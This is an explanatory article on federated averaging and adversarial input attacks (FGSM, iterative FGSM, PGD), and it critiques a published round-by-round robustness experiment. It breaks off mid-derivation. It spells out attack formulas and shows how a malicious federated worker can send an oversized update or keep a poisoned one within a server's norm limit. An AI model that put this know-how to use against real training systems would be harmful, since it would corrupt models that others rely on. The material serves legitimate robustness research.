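# Federated averaging under adversarial input perturbations: what happens to a shared model over communication rounds

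## How federated averaging works and how its inputs can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without collecting the data in one place. A server sends the current model, called the shared model, to the parties, called workers (papers also say clients, agents or devices). Each worker trains the model on its own data, and the server merges the results into a new model and starts again. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and proposed federated averaging, or FedAvg, the merging rule that most later work starts from. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2019 Google was using federated learning in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple was using it in iOS 13. It also describes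 a smaller-scale variety in which the workers are a handful of hospitals or companies.

Anyone who can compute a neural network's gradients can often make it misclassify an input through a change that people barely notice, if at all. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Models trained by federated averaging have the same weakness. Every worker receives a copy of the model and can therefore compute the gradients needed for an attack. The model also changes from round to round, so its vulnerability can change too.

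### One communication round

A communication round is one full cycle of sending, training and merging. It has five steps, as Avent and colleagues set them out:

1. The server picks some of the available workers. On phones, that might mean only those that are idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The picked workers download the current weights $w_t$.
3. Each worker $k$ trains the model on its own data and ends up with its own weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
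4. The server collects the results. It may drop workers that take too long.
5. The server computes the new shared model.

In FedAvg, the last step is an average in which each worker counts in proportion to its data. If worker $k$ holds $n_k$ examples and the workers in the round hold $n$ between them, then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

The server averages each weight in the network separately, counting each worker in proportion to its number of examples. For example, if three workers with 600, 300 and 100 examples finish local training with values of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 for one weight, the new shared value is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.50 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.36$. An unweighted mean would be about 0.53, much further from the value of the worker with 600 examples. Other aggregation rules exist, mostly for cases where the server does not trust every worker.

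Two settings control how much happens inside step 3. The number of local epochs, $E$, is how many passes a worker makes over its data before it reports back. The minibatch size, $B$, is how many examples go into each gradient step. With $E = 1$ and the worker's whole dataset as one batch, the worker takes exactly one step, and here FedAvg turns into something familiar. Let $F_k$ be the average loss on worker $k$'s data, $f$ the average loss on all the data pooled, and $\eta$ the learning rate. If there are $K$ workers with equal shares and all of them take part, every $n_k/n$ equals $1/K$, and

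$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(w_t - \eta \nabla F_k(w_t)\bigr) = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla F_k(w_t) = w_t - \eta \nabla f(w_t).$$

The right-hand side is one step of gradient descent on the pooled data. So in this special case the federated model and a centrally trained one have the same weights, and any attack works equally well on both.

People usually state this result for IID data, meaning that all workers draw their examples from the same distribution. It also holds for non-IID data and unequal shares, provided that every worker computes its gradient at the same point, $w_t$, and the average uses the right weights. Once workers take a second local step, they compute their gradients at different points, and the identity fails. How badly it fails depends on the distribution of the data.

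A toy case with one weight and two equally weighted workers shows the failure. Worker 1 has the loss $\tfrac12 (w-1)^2$, with its minimum at 1, and worker 2 has the steeper loss $2(w+1)^2$, with its minimum at −1. Starting from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, a single step takes worker 1 to 0.1 and worker 2 to −0.4. The average is −0.15, the same result as one step on the pooled loss. If both workers instead train until they reach their own minima, they return 1 and −1, and the average is 0 in this round and every later one. The pooled loss has its minimum at −0.6. More local training gives a worse answer here because the workers' losses have different minima. The divergence of the local models between two averagings is called model drift.

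With IID data, the workers' updates are mostly similar and drift stays small. With non-IID data, the workers' distributions differ, for instance in which classes they include. McMahan and colleagues tested both cases on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with 100 workers holding 600 training images each. They shuffled the images for the IID split. For the non-IID split, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 shards of 300, and gave each worker two shards, so most workers had only two digits. With five local epochs and batches of ten, a small convolutional network reached 99% test accuracy in 20 rounds on the shuffled split and 229 on the sorted one. The one-step version took 626 rounds on the shuffled split and 483 on the sorted one. Local work therefore saved many rounds on both splits, but far fewer when the workers held different digits.

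Averaging the weights of two good neural networks can produce a terrible one. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The averaged network was bad when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either original network. FedAvg meets this second condition because all participating clients start each round from the same $w_t$.

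MNIST is an easy test, and results on it may not carry over to other datasets. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of how data affect federated training, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) warn that MNIST's low-dimensional, balanced and well-separated classes can overstate how well a method generalizes, compared with harder datasets such as CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

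### Three ways to perturb an input

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The attacks instead hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input to change the input so that the loss rises. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the most an attack may change any single input value.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For an input $x$ with the correct label $y$, it computes

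$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\bigr).$$

Every pixel value changes by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Implementations then clip pixel values to the valid range, such as 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such tiny changes matter. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, then moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only $\epsilon$. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, $m = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ give a shift of 3.9, which can easily be enough to change the predicted class. Random noise of the same size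 shifts the output much less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

For a truly linear model one FGSM step is the best possible attack within the budget. A neural network curves, and a gradient taken at $x$ may point the wrong way by the time the input has moved by the full $\epsilon$. The iterative version (IFGSM, or the basic iterative method) therefore takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, defined it as

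$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{i+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\bigl\{x_i + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x_i, y))\bigr\},$$

where Clip pulls each value back to within $\epsilon$ of the original and into the valid pixel range. They worked on the 0–255 scale with $\alpha = 1$ and took the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$ as the number of steps, so a budget of 8 meant ten steps, enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the budget with a little to spare.

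Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\bigl(x_i + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x_i, y))\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ moves the point to the nearest one that the set allows. When $\mathcal{S}$ is "no value changes by more than $\epsilon$", projecting and clipping are the same operation. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss, so the loss goes up.) The practical difference lies in where the attack starts. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training*, a study that includes federated models, put it in one line: IFGSM starts at $x$ itself,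 PGD at $x$ plus random noise from within the budget. The manual for a widely used attack library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), likewise describes its basic iterative method as PGD with the random start switched off. A paper that reports "PGD" without a random start has run IFGSM.

A single input value can illustrate all three. Suppose the value is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.10, so the attack can move it anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. In this invented example, the loss falls from 1.5 at 0.40 to 0.3 at 0.48, rises to 1.1 at 0.56, and falls to 0.5 at 0.60, changing linearly between these points. Below 0.40, the loss keeps rising as the input decreases. At the starting value, the loss is 0.5 and increases with the input.

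| Attack | Path of the input value | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step of 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.5 |
| IFGSM, three steps of 0.04 | 0.50 → 0.54 → 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.9 |
| PGD, random start at 0.47, three steps of 0.04 | 0.47 → 0.43 → 0.40 → 0.40 | 1.5 |

FGSM's single step overshoots the peak at 0.56 and does not increase the loss. IFGSM moves toward the same peak, steps slightly past it, and turns back. PGD happens to start on the other side of the dip, so it moves left; its second step would reach 0.39, and the projection returns it to 0.40. This starting point was lucky. From a random start at 0.51, PGD would have gone to 0.55, 0.59 and back to 0.55, for a loss of 1.0. Attackers with enough compute run PGD from several starts and keep the result with the highest loss.

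The starting point seems to matter less on real images than it does here. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, though they acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss may exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark for testing defences.

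Kurakin and colleagues also found a gap between one-step and many-step attacks when they attacked Inception v3, an image classifier, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy of the classifier's top guess even at the smallest budgets, and larger budgets made little further difference until $\epsilon$ passed 32 out of 255. The basic iterative method did more damage than FGSM at every budget below 48.

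### A budget means nothing without a scale

An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 is measured in input units, which differ between papers. Some papers feed the network pixel values from 0 to 255, some rescale them to between 0 and 1, and some, such as *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019), rescale them to a range such as −1 to 1.

To go from the −1 to 1 scale to the 0 to 1 scale, add 1 and divide by 2. Apply this to an original value $x$ and to its perturbed version $x + 0.1$:

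$$\frac{(x + 0.1) + 1}{2} - \frac{x + 1}{2} = \frac{0.1}{2} = 0.05.$$

Converting an input from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1 means adding 1 and then halving. A perturbation is the difference between two inputs, so the added 1 cancels and the perturbation is simply halved. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 therefore becomes 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 steps between black and white in an 8-bit image. Someone who reads "$\epsilon = 0.1$" in a paper that uses the −1 to 1 range and reruns the test with that value on inputs from 0 to 1 doubles the maximum perturbation. The step size $\alpha$ must also be halved.

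| Budget as stated | Input scale | Share of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (Goodfellow and colleagues, MNIST) | 0 to 1 | 25% |
| 16 (Kurakin and colleagues, upper limit in their photo experiments) | 0 to 255 | 6.3% |
| 0.1 (the example above) | −1 to 1 | 5% |
| 8/255 (Dang and colleagues, illustrated attack on CIFAR-10) | 0 to 1 | 3.1% |

Even after conversion, a perturbation of the same share of the pixel range is not equally severe on different data. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and people can easily read the digits even after a perturbation of a quarter of the range. The same budget would badly degrade a colour photograph. If the experimenter has standardized the inputs by dividing each value by the standard deviation of the data, the budget needs one more conversion, which papers do not always report.

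### What an untrusted worker can do

An untrusted worker is one whose data or updates the server cannot verify. Avent and colleagues sort attacks by where the attacker intervenes: the training data, the update sent to the server, or the inputs to the finished model.

In the perturbed-training attack, a worker runs FGSM or PGD on its own images, leaves the labels unchanged, and then trains normally on the result. The server receives an update from a real training run on altered images. The procedure closely resembles adversarial training, a defence in which workers deliberately train on perturbed inputs with correct labels, so experiments are needed to determine whether the attack harms the shared model.

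A worker that alters its update has far more freedom than one that alters its data, because it can skip training and send any numbers it likes. In the three-worker example above, suppose an attacker controls the smallest worker, which has a tenth of the data, and wants the shared weight to be 1.0. The other two workers contribute 0.12 and 0.15 to the average, so the attacker sends 7.3, which contributes the remaining 0.73. Avent and colleagues note that altering data is a special case of altering updates, since bad data produce a bad update, while nobody has shown to what extent altering data can reproduce the effects of altering updates.

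A server can defend itself against the value 7.3 by limiting how far any update may lie from the current model, and this is where a confusing piece of vocabulary comes in. A hostile worker that knows the limit $r$ can train towards its own goal and, as it goes, pull its weights back to within $r$ of the shared model:

$$w \leftarrow \Pi_{\|w - w_t\| \le r}\bigl(w - \eta \nabla \ell(w)\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ is whatever loss the worker wants to minimize. Some federated-learning papers also call this procedure "PGD". The name is mathematically fair, but the procedure changes the weights during training, not the inputs to the finished model. A table that lists robustness "to PGD" can refer to either kind of attack, and only the method section will show which.

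In the remaining option, the worker trains honestly but keeps the copy of the model that the server sent, computes gradients on it, and uses them to perturb inputs that other people will feed to the model. Security researchers call having such a copy white-box access. If a model is kept on a company's servers, an attacker has to steal it or approximate it by sending queries, but in federated learning the server sends the model to workers in the broadcast step. A worker who took part only in a middle round has an outdated copy, which Avent and colleagues list separately as "stale whitebox" access.

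Papers do not always keep these situations apart. In *Learning while Respecting Privacy and Robustness to Distributional Uncertainties and Adversarial Data*, Sadeghi, Wang and colleagues (2020) set out to handle both "possibly untrusted" datasets at the workers and perturbed inputs in one formulation. That is a legitimate aim, but testing a cleanly trained model on perturbed inputs does not show how a worker with bad data would have affected training, nor does training with such a worker show how a cleanly trained model would handle perturbed inputs.

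### Two error rates and their curves

Clean error is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model gets wrong. Error under attack is the share that it gets wrong after a stated attack has perturbed them. With $N$ test inputs, a model $h_t$ after round $t$, and an attack $A$,

$$\text{clean error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}[h_t(x_i) \neq y_i], \qquad \text{error under attack} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}[h_t(A(x_i, y_i; h_t)) \neq y_i].$$

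Instead of adversarial error, many papers report adversarial or robust accuracy, which is one minus that error. Clean error and adversarial error can be very far apart on the same model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell threes from sevens. Its error was 1.6% on clean inputs and 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

Error under attack is specific to the attack and budget used. The worst-case error within that budget may be higher, because the attack may have missed the most damaging perturbation, as FGSM did in the one-value example. A low error under FGSM can mean that the model withstands perturbations or that FGSM overshoots, and running PGD as well helps distinguish the two.

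The curve of clean error over communication rounds shows how fast the shared model is learning its task. With ten classes, an untrained model is guessing, so its clean error starts near 90% and then drops. Error under attack starts at roughly the same level, because the untrained model already gets most inputs wrong and an attack can add few errors. It may then fall along with clean error, stay flat, or fall for a while and rise again. A growing gap between the curves means that the model is classifying more unmodified inputs correctly without learning to classify the same inputs correctly when they are perturbed.

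For this plot, the tester has to compute fresh perturbations against each round's model, which is why $A$ contains $h_t$. Perturbations left over from round 10 measure how well an old attack transfers to a newer model. If the budget is so large that the error stays at 100% throughout, the curve is flat and uninformative. Learning curves also often show the best accuracy so far instead of the accuracy at each round. McMahan and colleagues did this to count rounds, which is reasonable when the question is how soon a model reaches 99%. With accuracy under attack, however, this method would show a level line even if the model became easier to fool after round 50.

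Early evidence from centralized training showed that a model's error on clean inputs and its error under attack can change differently as training continues. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean and FGSM-perturbed digits, its clean validation error became very flat but its validation error under attack did not, and they used the error under attack to decide when to stop training.

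## A round-by-round test: error under IFGSM and PGD as training proceeds

Sadeghi and colleagues made a similar comparison for federated averaging, testing the shared model on clean and attacked images at each communication round. On MNIST, the clean error reached a reasonable level, the error under IFGSM did not improve, and the error under PGD got worse as training went on. Taken at face value, this means a model trained on clean data by FedAvg can become easier to fool the longer it trains. But the experiment is small, the paper omits some important settings, and the attack they present as PGD does not match the usual definition.

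### The set-up and the curves

A server and ten workers trained an image classifier on MNIST, with every worker taking part in every round. The data were IID, and each worker held an equal share of the training images, with all ten classes represented. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each worker had 6,000 if the whole set was used. The local batch size was 64. The same test was also run on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing with the same image size and number of classes.

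The centrally trained models in the same paper used a network with three convolutional layers (8×8, 6×6 and 5×5 filters, with 64, 128 and 128 channels) and one fully connected layer. The federated test presumably used the same network, since the paper mentions no other for it. The paper does not give the number of local epochs, $E$, for FedAvg.

The researchers compared FedAvg with their own method, distributionally robust federated learning (DRFL), which trains against the worst data distribution near the workers' data. Both attacks, IFGSM and PGD, had a budget of 0.1 and ran for ten iterations. Their FGSM formula clips pixel values to between −1 and 1. The budget is 5% of the pixel range if the images were on that scale, or 10% if they ran from 0 to 1.

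Both methods did reasonably well on clean MNIST images. Under IFGSM, DRFL's error kept falling from round to round, but FedAvg's did not. Under PGD, FedAvg's error rose; the paper does not describe DRFL's PGD curve in words. It shows the corresponding curves for Fashion-MNIST with IID shares without comment. *Learning while Respecting Privacy and Robustness to Adversarial Distributed Datasets*, a 2022 conference paper by Sadeghi and Giannakis, reports the same federated test and plots it over 40 rounds.

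Neither paper gives an error rate in its text, so "worse" under PGD could describe two very different curves. The error might start at 90%, the rate for an untrained model, and climb to 100%, in which case the model has lost only the 10% it used to get right by luck. Or the error might drop to 40% in the first few rounds and then climb to 80%. That would mean the model had some resistance to the attack and lost it through further training, which would be a far more interesting finding.

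The flat IFGSM curve has a similar problem, since a model that misclassifies every attacked image from the second round onwards also "does not improve". But DRFL's error fell under the same attack, so the attack was not too strong for every model.

### Clean training images, attacked test images

The workers in this experiment were honest and FedAvg trained on clean images. Sadeghi and colleagues changed only the test images.

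The FedAvg workers appear to have trained on clean images, with the attacks applied only in testing. The sentence that introduces the attacks is about testing, and nothing in the set-up alters FedAvg's training data. A reader could still conclude that the workers trained on PGD images, because the paper describes attacks "during each communication round" and FedAvg becoming worse as the model "gets progressively trained under the PGD attack". But in the paper's central tests, the networks trained on FGSM or IFGSM images made fewer errors under attack than the network trained on clean images. If the FedAvg workers had trained on PGD images, the error under PGD should have gone down, but it went up.

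The later journal version, *Learning Robust to Distributional Uncertainties and Adversarial Data* (Sadeghi, Wang and Giannakis, 2024), removes most of the remaining doubt. It describes the aim as making a trained model robust to outliers or adversarially contaminated samples at test time.

Sadeghi and colleagues write in their 2020 paper that the PGD curve motivates DRFL for data from "untrusted entities". That may well be a good motivation, but they did not test that case. No worker in the experiment altered its data or its updates, so the curves measure only the effect of attacks on the model's test inputs.

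### One class per worker

In a variant on Fashion-MNIST, each of the ten workers held images of only one class, which is about as non-IID as ten workers can get. Sadeghi and colleagues call these data distributions "highly perturbed", but they mean the mix of classes, and the pixels in the training images were unchanged.

They again measured the error on clean, IFGSM and PGD test images, and concluded that distributional shifts across workers "can indeed enhance testing performance when the samples are adversarially manipulated". This is surprising. A worker that only has images of sandals can bring its loss close to zero by predicting "sandal" for every image, and the server then averages ten models that have each learned to predict a different single class, which seems unlikely to make the shared model better at anything.

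It is also unclear what the improvement is relative to. It could mean that the one-class model had a lower error under attack than the IID model trained by the same method, or that DRFL's advantage over FedAvg was larger on the one-class split. Only the first would show that uneven data help.

Even if the one-class model did have the lower error under attack, slower training could explain it. In the paper's MNIST experiment, error under PGD rose with training, so an early model did better under PGD than a late one. Uneven data can slow training, as it did for McMahan and colleagues on MNIST. If the one-class split had this effect, the model at any given round had learned less than its IID counterpart, which may be why it resisted attacks better. A fairer test would compare the two models at the same clean error, even if they reach it in different rounds.

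The missing value of $E$ makes the comparison even harder to interpret. The split hardly matters for DRFL as printed, because each worker sends only one minibatch gradient per round. With one class per worker, the server gets the gradient of a mixed batch with 64 images of each class. FedAvg workers that make whole passes over their data would drift badly on the same split. The variant may therefore have exposed FedAvg to a severe shift and DRFL to almost none.

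### The PGD formula as printed

Sadeghi and colleagues start PGD from the original image, without a random start, and print this update (in the notation used above):

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x_i)}\bigl(x_i + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x_i, y))\bigr), \qquad B_\epsilon(x_i) = \{x : \|x - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The box $B_\epsilon$ has its centre at $x_i$, the current image, whereas standard PGD keeps it at the original. The step size is ten times the budget.

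Take the formula literally first. A step of 1 sends each pixel value to $x_i \pm 1$, and the projection pulls it back to $x_i \pm 0.1$. The box then moves along with the image, and the next step can add another 0.1. After ten steps a pixel may have changed by

$$10 \times 0.1 = 1.0 .$$

On a scale from −1 to 1, this is half the range, enough to turn every black or white pixel the same mid-grey and wipe out the digit. No classifier can be robust to that, and an error rate under such an attack would not measure robustness to small perturbations. They also write that PGD solves a maximization problem in which no pixel changes by more than $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, this agrees with the literal reading, but $\alpha$ could just as well be a slip for $\epsilon$.

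The paper defines IFGSM as ten iterations of the FGSM formula, which moves each pixel by 0.1 and clips the result only to between −1 and 1, so IFGSM can also move a pixel by as much as 1.0. As printed, the two attacks take identical steps and differ only in that IFGSM keeps pixels in the valid range, while PGD can push a background pixel from −1 down to −2. If the code matched the formulas and both attacks were run on the same models, invalid pixel values would have to be the reason one curve was flat and the other rose.

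That is hard to believe, and it is also hard to see how DRFL's error could keep falling under an IFGSM attack that may change every pixel by half the range. A misprint seems more likely. Sadeghi and colleagues build on *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) and use the same three filter sizes. In that paper, the printed projection is also centred on the current image, but the definition just below it centres the box on the original. Sadeghi and colleagues may have copied the formula into their 2020 paper with the mistake in it, and then written a definition to match.

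So suppose that the code kept the box on the original image. The step size of 1 is still strange. The box is only 0.2 wide, so wherever a pixel is inside it, a step of 1 overshoots and the projection leaves the pixel on an edge. Every iterate is a corner of the box:

$$x_{i+1} = x_0 + 0.1 \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x_i, y)).$$

The first step is exactly FGSM and moves the image to a corner of the box. If the gradient there has the same signs as at the original image, the attack stays at that corner for the other nine steps, and PGD gives the same result as FGSM with ten times the computation. If some of the signs have flipped, those pixels jump to the opposite edge. After the first step, the attack never computes a gradient inside the box, only at its corners, and it can end on a corner with a lower loss than one it already visited.

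The original formula from Sinha and colleagues allows a milder interpretation. Their step size multiplies an increment that already has size $\epsilon$, so a step size of 1 means a move of 0.1. If the box is centered on the original image, each pixel can have one of three values: the original, 0.1 above it, or 0.1 below it. The steps are still coarse, but a pixel whose gradient changes sign returns to its original value before it moves to the other side.

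Another possibility is that the 1 comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who used a step size of 1 for their iterative attack on images with pixel values from 0 to 255, though the paper offers no direct support for this. In that case, each step is about 0.008 on the scale from −1 to 1, and ten steps change a pixel by at most 0.078. No pixel then reaches the budget, so it doesn't matter where the box is centred.

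The table shows one pixel that starts at −0.50, with a budget of 0.1 and ten steps. In one case the gradient always points up, and in the other it alternates between up and down, starting with up.

| Interpretation | Gradient always up | Gradient flips each step |
|---|---|---|
| Box moves with the image, step of 1 (as printed) | ends at 0.50 | between −0.40 and −0.50, ends at −0.50 |
| Box stays on the original, step of 1 | ends at −0.40 | between −0.40 and −0.60, ends at −0.60 |
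| Box stays on the original, step of 1 × budget | ends at −0.40 | between −0.40 and −0.50, ends at −0.50 |
| Step of 1 on the 0–255 scale | ends at −0.42 | between −0.49 and −0.50, ends at −0.50 |

Related publications do not settle the matter. Sadeghi's doctoral thesis, *Robust, Deep, and Reinforcement Learning for Management of Communication and Power Networks* (2021), reprints the formula with the same moving box, step size of 1 and constraint in terms of $\alpha$. Sadeghi and Giannakis give only the budget and omit the attack formulas and step size.

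If the box moved, the rising curve is not evidence about error at a budget of 0.1, and it should not appear in any argument about small perturbations. If the box stayed on the original image, every misclassified image is a real failure within the budget, provided that its pixels are valid, so the measured error is a lower bound on the worst-case error.

But the error measured under an attack is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, so it can rise while the worst case stays the same. Suppose that at every round some perturbation within the budget would fool the model on 90% of the images, but an attack with oversized steps finds one for only 50% of all images at round 5 and 80% at round 40. The measured error rises by 30 points because the model has become easier for this particular attack to fool, although it is no more vulnerable overall. To check for this, one can rerun the test with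 small steps and several random starts and see whether the rise remains.

PGD was run without a random start, which makes it the same attack as IFGSM, and both used the same budget and ten steps. If error stayed flat under IFGSM but rose under PGD, some other setting must have differed, or the two curves came from different training runs. The contrast between "does not improve" under IFGSM and "becomes worse" under PGD is therefore weak evidence about the two types of attack.

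### Missing controls

The most important missing comparison is with a centrally trained model tested in the same way over time. With equal IID shares, drift should be small and the shared model should be close to a centrally trained one. A central model may well show the same rise in error under PGD. If it did, the cause would be continued training on clean data rather than averaging.

Existing results show that centrally trained models also have this weakness. Sinha and colleagues trained a network centrally on MNIST to at least 99% clean accuracy, without any defence, and it made more errors under projected-gradient attacks than any of the four networks they had trained on perturbed images. The central tests in the 2020 paper gave the same result for clean training. Both sets of tests plot error against attack size for models that had finished training, so they do not show whether a central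 model's error under attack would have risen from epoch to epoch.

The second missing control is federated adversarial training. In their central tests, Sadeghi and colleagues compared their algorithms with networks trained on FGSM and IFGSM images and with the method of Sinha and colleagues. In the federated test, they compared DRFL only with plain FedAvg, which has no defence. DRFL workers perturb their training images before they compute gradients, so DRFL would probably beat FedAvg under attack even if its distributional component contributed nothing. To show that this component helps, they would have needed a third curve, from workers that train on FGSM images and let the server average the results.

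A communication round may also involve very different amounts of training for the two methods. If the code followed the printed algorithm, each round of DRFL used 64 images from each worker, or 640 in all, so 40 rounds used 25,600 images, less than half of one pass over the training set. A FedAvg worker with $E = 1$ and 6,000 images takes 94 steps per round, and the ten workers together process all 60,000 images. By round 40, DRFL would have made 40 updates to the shared model, while each FedAvg worker would have made 3,760 local updates. If error under attack rises with long training on clean data, part of DRFL's advantage could come from its shorter training. Plotting both methods against the number of images processed, or against clean error, would remove this problem.

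Finally, the papers report no repeated runs with different random seeds, and no error bars. A different set of initial weights, or a different shuffle of the data, could change the slope of the curve. Sampling error is a smaller concern, because with all 10,000 MNIST test images it is at most about half a percentage point for each point on the curve. The thesis and the conference paper do not make up for the missing runs, since they describe the same set-up and findings in nearly the same words and look like further reports of one experiment. Five runs with different seeds would have shown whether the error under PGD rises consistently or rose only in the plotted run.

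## Theory: why error under attack can rise while clean error falls

The usual explanation for a rise in error under attack applies to ordinary training, with or without workers and averaging. In ordinary training, a model learns to use any input feature that helps predict the label, even weakly. Many weak features together can predict the label very well, so the model comes to use them as training continues. But a small change to the input is enough to reverse a weak feature, and an attack that can change every input value can reverse all of them at once. If the model learns strong features first and weak ones later, clean error falls while error under attack rises.

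There is good evidence that such features exist and that ordinary training uses them. The claim about the order is less well supported. If it is wrong, the model may be fragile from the start, with no later rise in error under attack.

### Many weak features make a strong one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built the argument on an artificial task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95, and its opposite otherwise. Each of $d$ further features is a normal variable with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each of these features is nearly useless for predicting the label on its own. But the average of all $d$ has the same mean and a variance of $1/d$, so with $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$ its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time,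 compared with 95% for the first feature.

An attack with a budget of $2\eta$ per feature can shift the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average of the weak features then indicates the wrong class as reliably as it indicated the right one before the attack. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, this takes a change of 0.06 per feature, which is small compared with the values of a strong feature, 1 and −1.

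Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this setting, any classifier with clean error of at most $\delta$ has accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ under an attack with a budget of at least $2\eta$. When $p = 0.95$, this bound is $19\delta$.

| Clean error at most | Error under attack at least |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 4% | 24% |
| 2% | 62% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 98.1% |

The right-hand column gives a lower bound on error under attack. A model with 4% clean error and 90% error under attack can reach 1% clean error while its error under attack falls to 85%. The theorem therefore guarantees that a very accurate model is fragile on this task, but it guarantees a rise in error under attack only for a model that was reasonably robust earlier.

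Real images show a similar trade-off, at least in a simple case. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST, using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and accuracy under attack fell.

In deep networks, features are harder to pin down than pixels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$:

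$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

The loss in ordinary training depends only on clean inputs, so it does not penalize a model for using features that predict the label on clean inputs but not under attack. Such features are useful but non-robust.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which a network learned from images that look mislabelled to a person. Each CIFAR-10 training image was assigned a target class, perturbed slightly until an ordinary network classified it as that class, and relabelled to match. A new network trained on these images got 63.3% right on normal test images with correct labels when the target classes were random, and 43.7% when each original class always mapped to the same target class. Guessing gives 10%, and training on the original data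 gave 95.3%. With the fixed mapping, the visible content of every training image indicated the wrong class, so the network can only have learned the right classes from the tiny perturbations.

Not every adversarial example has to work this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights and involve no predictive feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist. Bugs are a less natural explanation for a steady rise in error under attack, because there is an obvious reason for more training to keep adding useful features but not for it to keep adding blind spots.

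### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, two classes have means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$. One strong feature has mean 1 and noise (standard deviation) 0.5, and 100 weak features each have mean 0.02 and noise 0.1, all independent. The attack can change each feature by up to $\epsilon = 0.03$.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, one FGSM step is the best possible attack. It lowers the score of the correct class by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The scores are normally distributed, so with noise covariance $S$ and the normal distribution function $\Phi$,

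$$\text{error under attack} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu - \epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sqrt{w^\top S w}}\right).$$

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives this formula in a slightly more general form. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the clean error.

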